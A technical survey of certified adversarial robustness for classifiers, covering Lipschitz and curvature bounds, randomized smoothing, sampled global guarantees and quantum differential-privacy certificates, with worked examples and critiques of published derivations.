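Du and colleagues work out Δf for the kernel perceptron, a simple classifier that compares each input with M stored training examples. Its score for class 0 is

y₀(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ(xᵢ · x)ⁿ,

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its label and wᵢ a trained weight. A higher degree n allows a more curved boundary. The score for class 1 is 1 − y₀(x), and all inputs have length 1.

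They bound the sensitivity in three steps. Let u and v be the products xᵢ · x and xᵢ · x′ for two inputs. Both lie between −1 and 1, and they differ by at most the distance between x and x′. Next, uⁿ − vⁿ equals u − v times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1 in size, so raising to the power n multiplies the difference by at most n. Adding up the training examples gives a sensitivity of at most n·M·w for y₀, where w is the largest |wᵢyᵢ|. A factor of √2 accounts for the second score, which moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The certificate is

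R ≤ b·ln g / (2√2·n·M·w),

where g is the ratio of the two noisy scores. With b = 1, M·w = 1 and g = 9, the radius is 0.78 for n = 1, 0.39 for n = 2 and 0.08 for n = 10. (Measuring the shift as a sum, as Laplace noise on both scores requires, replaces √2 with 2 and lowers each figure by 29%.)

Du and colleagues use this 1/n to show that a classical certificate can depend on details of the model. It does, but their derivation exaggerates the dependence. A product can change at the full rate n only when it is close to 1, where x almost coincides with the training example. Since all inputs have length 1, x can then move only nearly at right angles to the training example, which barely changes the product. For a single training example with weight 1, the steepest slope over inputs of length 1 is about 2.0 at n = 10 and 6.1 at n = 100, while the bound uses 10 and 100. This slope grows roughly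 as 0.61·√n, so a more careful bound for the same classifier would shrink as 1/√n rather than 1/n.

### What the output layer gives on its own

The last step in nearly every classifier is the softmax function, which turns logits into scores. It gives class k, with logit z_k, the score e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)). Because this function is fixed, its Lipschitz constant is too, which might seem to offer a certificate that needs no facts about the model.

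Luo and colleagues show that the constant is exactly ½ for any number of classes, correcting the value of 1 in some earlier work, and they credit Nair (2025) with the same result. When the logits move a small distance in a direction u, a list of K numbers with ℓ₂ length 1, the scores change at a rate no greater than the largest possible variance of u_k, where k is a class drawn at random with probabilities equal to the scores. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range. Two entries of a list of length 1 differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most ¼ · 2 = ½. Two classes with scores of ½ each reach this bound.

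The scores therefore give a radius in terms of the logits. The difference between two logits is ln(y_A/y_B), whatever the other classes score, so the nearest tie is at distance ln(y_A/y_B)/√2. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 1.55. This radius is exact and holds for every network with a softmax output. Using the constant ½ and the margin of 0.8 gives a smaller radius, 1.13, because the softmax changes more slowly away from a tie.

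But an attacker changes the input, not the logits. Turning 1.55 into a distance between inputs requires dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the softmax. A constant of 1 leaves the radius at 1.55, while a constant of 100 reduces it to 0.0155.

### A certificate from the curvature of the loss

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) try to get more information about robustness from the last layer. They call a model robust at an input if no change to that input within distance δ raises the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by more than a set tolerance. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln of the correct class's score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105. If this loss stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, the label cannot change, because the correct class keeps more than half of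 the total score.

The last layer multiplies a list of m features h by a weight matrix W, with one row per class, to produce the logits. A change in the features therefore has the same effect as a suitable change in W. People have long suspected that models are more robust if their loss is flat, meaning that it curves little when the weights change, and this equivalence makes the idea precise. Expanding the loss in powers of the change gives a term for its slope, a term for its curvature and a remainder. Walter and colleagues assume that training has reached a minimum, drop the slope and arrive at

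loss increase ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²)·κ + (δ³ / 24r³)·K·m·L⁶.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that produce the features, r is a lower bound on the length of h, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − Σ y_k²) measures curvature.

This bound weakens as the number of classes K grows, and it also depends on properties of the model. Its last term contains K times the number of features m, which is 5,120 for 10 classes and 512 features. As the curvature approaches zero, the radius approaches a limit proportional to 1/∛(K·m), so multiplying the number of classes by eight halves that limit. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

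Their experiments show why flatness is a poor guide to the label. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 50 changes no predictions, so every input's true radius stays the same. But it kept the loss almost constant along the path of an attack until a certain point, where the loss rose sharply. In another test, the curvature peaked near the boundary between classes and then fell almost to zero at the adversarial examples, which the network misclassified with high confidence.

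### A counterexample to the curvature certificate

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that dropping the slope makes the certificate unsound. At a minimum over a whole set of training examples, the slopes of the individual losses add up to zero, but each of them can be different from zero. The counterexample is small enough to check by hand:

1. The model has one feature, which is the input x itself, and two classes, 0 and 1. The training set contains the input x = 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0.
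2. The lowest average loss is where class 1 scores ⅔ at x = 1. Weights of 0 for class 0 and ln 2 for class 1 achieve this.
3. With respect to class 1's weight, the slope of the loss is −⅓ for each example with label 1 and +⅔ for the one with label 0. The three slopes add up to zero, although none of them is zero.
4. Now move an example with label 1 from x = 1 to x = 0.99. Its loss rises from ln(1 + 2⁻¹) to ln(1 + 2^(−0.99)), an increase of 2.32×10⁻³.
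5. In the bound, δ = 0.01, r = 0.99, L = 1, K = 2, m = 1 and κ = 0.214. The curvature term is 1.09×10⁻⁵ and the last term 0.01×10⁻⁵, so the bound is 1.10×10⁻⁵.

The actual increase is more than 210 times the supposed maximum. The missing slope term accounts for nearly all of it, because the loss changes with x at a rate of ⅓·ln 2, or about 0.231, so a move of 0.01 adds about 2.31×10⁻³. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the published formula certifies a radius of 0.0299. The move of 0.01 is well inside this radius, but it raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

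The example refutes the guarantee about the loss, but the label does not change. Class 1 still scores 0.665 at x = 0.99, and the two classes do not tie until x = 0. The error affects only part of Walter and colleagues' derivation. Their general inequality, before they drop the slope, gives a valid limit of about 3.3×10⁻³ here. Opazo adds that they could drop the slope if each example were at its own minimum, but that with this loss no finite weights achieve that unless the features are all zero. The conference's page for Walter and colleagues' (2026) paper has no correction or reply.

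The curvature measure has a second flaw, similar to the problem of rescaled layers. Adding the same number to both weights in the example leaves every score unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but it changes ‖W‖². Adding 10 raises κ from 0.214 to about 95 and shrinks the supposed radius from 0.0299 to 0.0014, although both models compute the same function.

### The repaired bound and its looseness

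Opazo's repair restores the slope and measures the weights only by their differences. If the features change by a vector of length s, then

loss increase ≤ s·‖g‖ + (D²/8)·s²,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between any two rows of W. The proof uses the same fact about variance as the softmax constant. The curvature in any direction is the variance of the rows' components in that direction, which cannot exceed D²/4. Neither the number of classes nor the number of features appears in this bound. In the counterexample it gives 2.3165×10⁻³, just above the actual 2.3158×10⁻³. The radius for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.00043, about a seventieth of the unsound one.

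Opazo tested the bound on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 test images each. For each image, the test moved the features in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by a fixed fraction of their length:

| Change, as a fraction of the features' length | Slope term ÷ curvature term of the original bound (median) | Repaired bound ÷ actual increase (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,060 | 1.04 |
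| 0.0001 | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 38 |

The actual increase never exceeded the repaired bound, but it exceeded the original curvature term for every network and image at the first four sizes, and in 98% of cases at the largest. So the missing slope matters in trained networks as well as in the constructed example. For a tolerance of 0.1, the radius from curvature alone was too large in 24% of cases.

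The repaired bound is nearly exact for tiny changes because the slope term dominates there. For larger changes it relies on D²/8, which assumes the greatest curvature the weights allow, as if the two classes with the most different weights were tied. A confident network is far from this, and at a change of 1% the bound is typically 38 times too large.

All these figures describe changes to the features. To get a radius for the input, one has to divide them by the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features, which is unknown after ordinary training.

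## Certificates from queries alone: randomized smoothing and sampled guarantees

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input, which limits how fast the class scores can change, so the network's Lipschitz constant is not needed. The score of a class is the probability that the original model, or base classifier, gives that label to a noisy copy of the input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

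### The procedure

Cohen and colleagues certify an input x in four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Run the base classifier on these copies and note the most frequent label, A.
2. Run the base classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. Compute from this count a lower limit p_A for the score of A. The risk that this limit is above the true score is at most 0.1%.
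4. If p_A is above one half, return label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, return no answer.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label that came first partly by luck would otherwise get too high an estimate.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of the copies as A. The certified radius is 0.38 after 100 copies, 0.56 after 1,000, 0.61 after 10,000 and 0.63 after 100,000. With exact scores it would be 0.64. Large samples matter more when the score is close to 1, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply there. Even so, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this σ is 1.9, or 3.8σ, which requires a unanimous vote.

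### A radius from total variation distance

The score of A at x is the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in the set of images that the base classifier labels A. The score at another input x′ is the probability that a noisy copy of x′ falls in the same set. These two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two noisy copies, whatever the set looks like.

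For Gaussian noise, the largest difference occurs for the half of the space that is closer to x than to x′. If the inputs are a distance r apart, the edge of this half is r/2 from each of them. A noisy copy of x lands in it with probability Φ(r/2σ), and a noisy copy of x′ with probability 1 − Φ(r/2σ). The total variation distance is therefore 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, and the label is safe while

2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 < (p_A − p_B)/2,

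where p_B is the score of the runner-up. This is the half-margin rule for quantum classifiers with total variation distance in place of trace distance. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, half the margin is 0.4, so Φ(r/2σ) has to stay below 0.7. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 0.524.

### A larger radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives a larger radius from the same scores. It identifies which base classifier with the required score for A at x has the lowest possible score for A at x′. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes this classifier as assigning label A to the noisy images that are likely around x but unlikely around x′.

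The worst-case classifier gives label A to the noisy images with the highest ratio of probability density around x to density around x′, taking just enough of them for their total probability around x to reach p_A. Swapping any of these images for others with the same total probability around x could only raise A's score at x′, because the others have a lower ratio.

With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of this ratio is (r² − 2rt)/2σ², where t is how far the noisy image lies from x in the direction of x′. The ratio falls steadily as t grows, so A gets everything up to a flat boundary at t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Around x′, the boundary is closer by r, and the score of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the score of B at x′ is highest if B occupies everything beyond a flat boundary on the far side, where it reaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as

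r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For the running example, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.641. Statisticians use the lemma to decide which of two sources produced a single noisy sample. The tight bound for quantum classifiers by Weber and colleagues is based on the quantum version of that test.

The total variation radius is smaller because it allows for the largest possible drop in score from any starting point. At a distance of 0.524, a score can drop by 0.4, but only from 0.7 to 0.3. A score that starts at 0.9 can drop by at most 0.31 at that distance, to 0.59, because the boundary is further out, where fewer noisy copies can switch from A to another class. It can't reach one half until the distance is 0.641.

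The gap between the two radii therefore depends on the scores. For σ = 0.5:

| Scores of A and B | Total variation radius | Neyman–Pearson radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.659 | 1.163 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.674 | infinite |

With uniform noise, the two methods agree. Lee and colleagues add a random number between −γ and γ to each coordinate, so the noisy copies fill a cube around the input. The density ratio is 1 wherever the cubes around x and x′ overlap, so it does not matter where in the overlap a noisy image falls. The lowest possible score at x′ is p_A minus the fraction of the cube around x that lies outside the cube around x′, and this fraction equals the total variation distance.

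Cohen and colleagues also mention a more general result, which other researchers published later. When any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over the noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most r/σ if the input moves by a distance r. Applying this bound to the score of each class proves the Neyman–Pearson radius. The smoothed scores of every base classifier therefore have a known Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, after Φ⁻¹ is applied to them.

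### Why no larger radius is possible from the scores

The Neyman–Pearson radius is tight because a flat boundary between A and B can lie at the certified distance, as in the earlier linear example. With σ = 0.5, a plane 0.641 from x leaves 90% of the noisy copies on A's side. If x moves 0.641 straight towards the plane, the copies split evenly, and a slightly longer move changes the prediction. Since the plane could face any direction, no move longer than 0.641 is guaranteed to be safe.

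The exact scores of all K classes certify no larger a radius than the top two scores alone. The worst classifier can assign the remaining classes to strips between the regions of A and B, sized to match their scores at x. With this classifier, B still has a higher score than A at any distance beyond the radius.

According to *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), the Neyman–Pearson certificate is the tightest only if we know nothing beyond the scores under a single noise distribution. Ettedgui and colleagues tighten the certificate by using scores under several noise levels. They still use a single noise level for the predictions, so the extra queries do not change the classifier.

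For trained networks, Cohen and colleagues tested how far the certified radius falls below the true one by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. Among images with a correct and certified prediction, the attack found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% and within twice the radius for 53%. So for about half of these images, the certified radius is at least half the true one. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for the rest, because a stronger attack might have succeeded on them.

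### Where the number of classes matters

The four-step procedure estimates only the score of A. The other classes share the remaining 1 − p_A, and in the worst case one of them has all of it. Substituting 1 − p_A for p_B reduces the general formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which does not depend on the number of classes, K.

In a two-class problem, one class always has at least half the score, but with more classes it can be harder for any class to pass one half. With seven classes, A may have 0.4 and the others 0.1 each. For σ = 0.5, the short formula then certifies nothing, but the formula with the runner-up gives a radius of 0.257. If A has 0.6 and each of four rivals has 0.1, the short formula gives 0.127 and the runner-up formula gives 0.384.

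Nobody knows in advance which rival class is second, so using the runner-up's score requires an upper limit that holds for every rival at once. Lee and colleagues call this guarantee statistically challenging to obtain for deep networks. The simplest safe method divides the accepted risk by the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, a total risk of 0.1% becomes one in a million for each class, which makes the error for each score about 1.4 times as large under the error formula √(ln(1/α) / 2N) from the quantum example.

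Even with that correction, estimating every class can give a larger radius. Suppose that out of 1,000 noisy copies, 60% get label A and no other label gets more than 10%. Estimating A alone guarantees a score of 0.541 and a radius of 0.05. Estimating all 1,000 classes guarantees only 0.517 for A but also caps every other label's score at 0.183, which gives a radius of 0.24. If A gets 90% of the copies and B gets the other 10%, estimating the other classes only reduces precision.

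### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 photographs in the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius, where the top two classes are almost tied.

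The noise also costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, while the certified radius in the running example is 0.641. An ordinary network has not been trained on images this noisy and may label them almost at random, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images. The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but usually only one that classifies noisy images well gets a useful radius.

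Another option is to remove the noise before classifying. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a vision transformer behind a separate denoising model, with σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 51.6%, compared with 47.6% for an older network trained on noisy images. At a radius of 0.75, the figures were 48.2% and 41.1%.

An ℓ₂ radius allows large changes to a few values but only tiny changes to all of them. With a radius of 0.641, an attacker may change a single value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacker instead spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by less than half a step, which is too little for a digital image to represent. In the small images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values, each can change by about 3 steps.

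Higher resolution need not make this worse because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which gives it four times the certified radius. This offsets having 16 times as many values, so the change allowed per value stays the same.

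Switching to uniform noise does not help against changes spread evenly across the input. For a score of 0.9 and noise drawn uniformly from [−γ, γ], the formula of Lee and colleagues allows each of the d input values to change by up to 2γ(1 − 0.6^(1/d)). For CIFAR-10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that is about 0.0003, compared with 0.012 for Gaussian noise.

### Fewer samples and a proxy certificate

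Much of the sampling is unnecessary for easy images. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reducing it on CIFAR-10, starting from 10,000 copies per image. Setting a separate budget for each image after a small pilot sample cut the average to 2,373 copies at the looser of two settings. Stopping when further copies seemed unlikely to raise the radius cut it to 2,758. The reported certified accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 70.9%. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), however, existing ways to speed up certification still need extensive sampling or additional assumptions about training.

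Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a low-compute test, which they call a proxy certificate. The test runs the base classifier on one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the score of the predicted label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. An approval is false if the full certificate rejects the image, so they raise the threshold until the test rarely approves such images.

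They also have to allow for attackers, who can move an input to make approval more likely. The Neyman–Pearson bound limits this effect. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of size r, the rate without an attack must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. The threshold therefore has to rise with the radius, and the test approves fewer images. On ImageNet, with the older network, the certified accuracy was:

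| Radius | Full smoothing certificate | Proxy certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

There is no result at a radius of 0.75 because the permitted rate of false approvals there is only 0.08%. The formula adds one to the number of false approvals as a safety margin, so the lowest rate it can establish with 500 images is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A variant that runs up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this limit. With the vision transformer, this variant approved 38.9% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

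The proxy needs 51 runs of the network, one for the approval and 50 for the label, which is about 39 times fewer than the full certificate's 2,000. It can also serve as a first filter, with the full certificate as a fallback for the images it rejects. Used this way, it takes an average of 829 runs at a radius of 0.14, only 2.4 times fewer than the full certificate.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. An ordinary smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each input. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are approved when an attack has changed their label, so the rate can be higher than 5% for some classes. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones, the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be false at a radius of 0.5, where the proxy approves 29% of images. The measured rate was much lower, at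 0.26% of all inputs.

### Predicting the scores instead of sampling them

Park and colleagues certify new images without sampling. They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the resulting scores from the clean image. On separate calibration images, they measure how far the surrogate's top score lies above the sampled one and choose an offset that covers most of these errors. For a new image, they subtract the offset from the surrogate's top score and use the result as p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

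Preparing the surrogate takes about as many runs as certifying every training image once. It therefore saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries compared with full sampling, and after about 200,000 on CIFAR-10 compared with the two sample-saving methods at their stricter settings.

They report that certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling on four sets of images. But this comparison accepts a 25% risk that the bound on the top score is wrong, whereas 0.1% is usual for smoothing. A stricter risk level requires a larger offset. Since no score exceeds 1 and a certificate needs more than one half after the subtraction, an offset of 0.5 or more rules out every certificate:

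| Images | Offset at 25% risk | Offset at 1% risk | Reported certified accuracy, both levels | Recalculated at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 87.4% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 70.3% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | 27.4% | 0% |

The last column follows from other figures in the paper. With an offset of 0.40, for example, every certified CIFAR-10 image has a corrected score between 0.5 and 0.6. Park and colleagues report that 65.3% of images fall between 0.5 and 0.75 and that the surrogate labels 84.1% of these correctly, so 55% of all images are in that range and correctly labeled. The reported accuracies do not change with the offset, although the paper's definition requires a corrected score above 0.5. They are probably the surrogate's plain accuracy, in which case the agreement within 0.84 points is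 little evidence about certificates.

The surrogate's label and radius also have no guarantee if an attacker has already altered the image. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier around an image from the same source as the calibration images, but for an altered image the surrogate has to predict scores for an input from a different source. The proxy certificate does cover altered images, because its threshold includes an allowance for them.

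### A guarantee for most inputs at once

All these methods certify one input at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead estimate how robust a classifier is across the inputs it is likely to receive. They draw a large random sample and record, for each input, the classifier's confidence (its top score) and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A separate tool called the robustness oracle, which can be an attack or a verification program, supplies the distance.

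A counterexample to "every prediction with confidence of at least κ has a radius of at least ρ" is an input with confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ. On a chart of radius against confidence, all such inputs lie in one corner. If a large enough sample has no points in that corner, counterexamples are probably rare.

For a single choice of κ and ρ, if counterexamples made up a share ε of all inputs, a sample of s inputs would miss them all with probability (1 − ε)^s. For ε = 0.0001, this probability falls below 0.5% after about 53,000 inputs. As in an opinion poll, the required sample size does not depend on how large or complicated the population is.

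Blohm and colleagues want the statement to hold for every κ and ρ simultaneously, which takes a larger sample. The size depends on the VC dimension of the corner regions, which is the largest number of points from which such regions can pick out every possible subset. Here it is 2. Among any three points, take the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest confidence. Any corner region that contains both also contains the third, so no region can separate them from it. The sample size s then has to satisfy

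s ≥ (2 / (ε·ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))),

where δ is the accepted risk that the sample misses a region it should have hit. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the answer is 989,534 inputs, about 19 times as many as for a single κ and ρ.

This formula does not include the number of pixels, the number of classes or the learning algorithm, because every input becomes a point on the same two-dimensional chart. According to the lay summary of *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, the number of tests does not grow with the size or complexity of the system. However, each test takes longer on larger or more complex systems. With an attack as the oracle, a full run took about 12 seconds for a small network on handwritten digits and about 5 hours for a network with 9.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10. With a verification program as the oracle, a run took 4 hours for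 a digit network with 1.7 million parameters, even though Blohm and colleagues had relaxed the requirements and used only 31,635 inputs.

The larger sample guarantees, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the inputs with confidence of at least κ have a radius below ρ. The 1% is ε divided by 0.01, where 0.01 is the smallest share of inputs that must reach confidence κ. If a smaller share reaches it, the sample contains too few such inputs to support a statement about them.

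The theory also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as future inputs. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of Λ, the bound rises from ε/0.01 to (ε + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). A distance of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Blohm and colleagues had far fewer than a million real images, so they added Gaussian noise to these, which may put the sample much further than 0.005 from real images. They therefore checked the guarantees on separate test images. In 211 of 230 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee, and most of the violations in the other 19 were slight.

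If the oracle is an attack, the recorded distances are only upper bounds on the true radii, so the guarantee covers only resistance to that attack. A verification program gives true lower bounds, but only for networks small enough for it to handle.

This method does not certify individual inputs. Up to 1% of the confident predictions may have a smaller radius than stated, and the result does not show which ones. Failures on random inputs would therefore be rare, but an attacker can deliberately search for these exceptions.

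## The certificate that uses only the number of classes

Randomized smoothing obtains a certificate from noise that the user adds to the input. Du and colleagues obtain one from noise inside a quantum computer, which engineers normally try to remove. Suppose depolarising noise of total strength p acts in the circuit of a classifier with K classes, and let g be the top noisy score divided by the runner-up's at some input state. The label then stays the same at every trace distance below

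R = p(√g − 1) / (K(1 − p)).

In the running example with p = 0.5, the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3, so g is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.26. That is less than the 0.4 from the half-margin rule.

### Differential privacy for quantum states

Zhou and Ying (2017) defined a version of differential privacy for quantum states in *Differential Privacy in Quantum Computation*. In the form Du and colleagues use, two states are neighbours if their trace distance is at most a chosen τ. An algorithm has ε-quantum differential privacy if, for any two neighbours and any set of measurement outcomes, the probability of that set for one state is at most e^ε times its probability for the other.

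*A unifying framework for differentially private quantum algorithms* (2023) describes the choice of neighbours as one of the main difficulties in adapting differential privacy to quantum states. Aaronson and Rothblum call two states neighbours if an operation on a single part of the system, such as one qubit, turns one into the other. Such neighbours can be far apart in trace distance. Du and colleagues need a guarantee for every small change, including changes spread over all the qubits, so they define neighbours by trace distance.

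Without noise, no finite ε is enough. An outcome can have probability 0 at one state and 0.02 at a neighbour, and no factor turns 0 into 0.02. Noise solves this by giving every outcome some minimum probability. According to *Bridging Quantum Computing and Differential Privacy* (2024), Zhou and Ying were the first to suggest using the unavoidable noise of quantum hardware in this way. For depolarising noise on a system whose density matrix has D rows, their bound, as restated in *Tuning Quantum Computing Privacy through Quantum Error Correction* (2023), is

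ε = ln(1 + D(1 − p)τ/p).

This bound weakens quickly as the number of qubits grows. For 10 qubits, p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, it allows a probability to change by a factor of 21.5. The factor is this large because the bound covers every possible measurement, including one that tests for a single state out of 1,024. A classifier performs only one measurement, which is often much coarser. Du and colleagues therefore replace D with a smaller number, which in the best case is the number of classes.

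### The derivation

Suppose first that the noise acts once, just before the measurement, and that every class scores 1/K at the completely mixed state. The certificate then follows in four steps:

1. Because scores are linear, the noise turns a score y into p/K + (1 − p)y. The original score cannot be negative, so every noisy score is at least p/K.
2. Moving the input by a trace distance of τ changes each original score by at most τ. It therefore changes each noisy score by at most (1 − p)τ.
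3. Dividing the largest possible change by the smallest possible score bounds the ratio. A noisy score at one state is at most 1 + K(1 − p)τ/p times the same class's noisy score at the other. This factor is e^ε.
4. By the privacy lemma of Lecuyer and colleagues, the label is safe if g is greater than e^(2ε), the square of this factor. Solving for τ gives the formula for R.

In the running example with p = 0.5, no noisy score can be below 0.25. A move of 0.1 changes a noisy score by at most 0.05, and therefore by a factor of at most 1.2. The lemma requires a lead of 1.2², or 1.44, and the actual lead is 2.33, so the label cannot change. The required lead reaches 2.33 at a distance of 0.264, which is the certified radius.

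The certified radius grows with the noise, although the margin shrinks:

| Noise p | Noisy scores | Ratio g | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.896 and 0.104 | 8.62 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 6.14 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.264 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 1.17 | 0.376 |

With little noise, the minimum score p/K is tiny, so the bound has to allow for a rival class's score growing many times over. More noise raises the minimum, which more than makes up for the smaller lead.

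More classes lower the minimum. With p = 0.5 and a noisy ratio of 2, the certified radius is 0.21 for two classes, 0.041 for ten and 0.0004 for a thousand.

### Why the circuit and the position of the noise drop out

The trained part of a quantum classifier is a unitary operation U, which changes a state ρ into UρU†, where U† is the inverse of U. Unitary operations do not change the trace distance between two states, so step 2 holds for any circuit. They also leave the completely mixed state I/D unchanged, because U(I/D)U† = I/D.

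The second property explains why the noise can act anywhere in the circuit. Suppose it acts halfway through. With probability p, the state becomes completely mixed, and the remaining gates cannot change it. With probability 1 − p, the state passes through the remaining gates unaffected by the noise. The result is the same as if the noise had acted at the end.

LaRose and Coyle (2020), in *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers*, prove this for any number of noisy layers by adding one layer at a time. The original state survives a circuit only if it survives every layer, so layers with noise p₁ to p_l act like a single layer with

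p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_l).

Ten layers with 5% noise each therefore amount to p = 0.40. The order of the layers does not matter because multiplication is commutative. In the published version of their paper, Du and colleagues point out that a user can also switch off the noise in every layer except one.

The argument holds only if the noise acts on all the qubits. Many circuits add helper qubits in a known state to the input. If the noise randomises only the input, the helper qubits stay in that state, and the scores can then depend on the circuit.

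The steps after the noise must also leave the completely mixed state unchanged, which rules out resetting a qubit to "zero". LaRose and Coyle mention that some quantum networks measure part of the system midway and use the result to choose later steps. Their proof does not directly cover such networks.

### How much of the space each class covers

The first step of the derivation gave every class a score of 1/K at the completely mixed state, but in general class k scores Tr(Π_k)/D, its share of the measured space. The noisy score is p times this share plus (1 − p)y, so the formula with K is correct only if all the shares are equal.

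A two-class quantum neural network usually meets this condition. It measures a single qubit and predicts one class for 0 and the other for 1. Each result covers exactly half of the space, however many qubits the circuit has.

Du and colleagues do not state the condition in terms of shares. They write the privacy bound with a quantity called D_meas, the dimension of the measurement operators:

ε = ln(1 + D_meas(1 − p)τ/p).

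D_meas is the dimension of the measured part of the system. It is 2 for one qubit, 4 for two and 8 for three, and it is at least K. The bound with D_meas holds even if the shares are unequal. The printed proof has D − D_meas in places where it should have D/D_meas, but the result is correct. The certificate depends only on the number of classes if D_meas equals K, or if the shares are equal for some other reason.

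The four results of a two-qubit measurement cannot be divided equally among three classes. If one class takes two of the results, the shares are ¼, ¼ and ½, and the formula has to use 4 instead of 3. Classifying ten digits requires four qubits and a D_meas of 16. Assigning every result to one class can give equal shares only if the number of classes is a power of two. A designer can make the shares equal by assigning the leftover results to a class at random. With three classes and four results, each class then has a share of ⅓.

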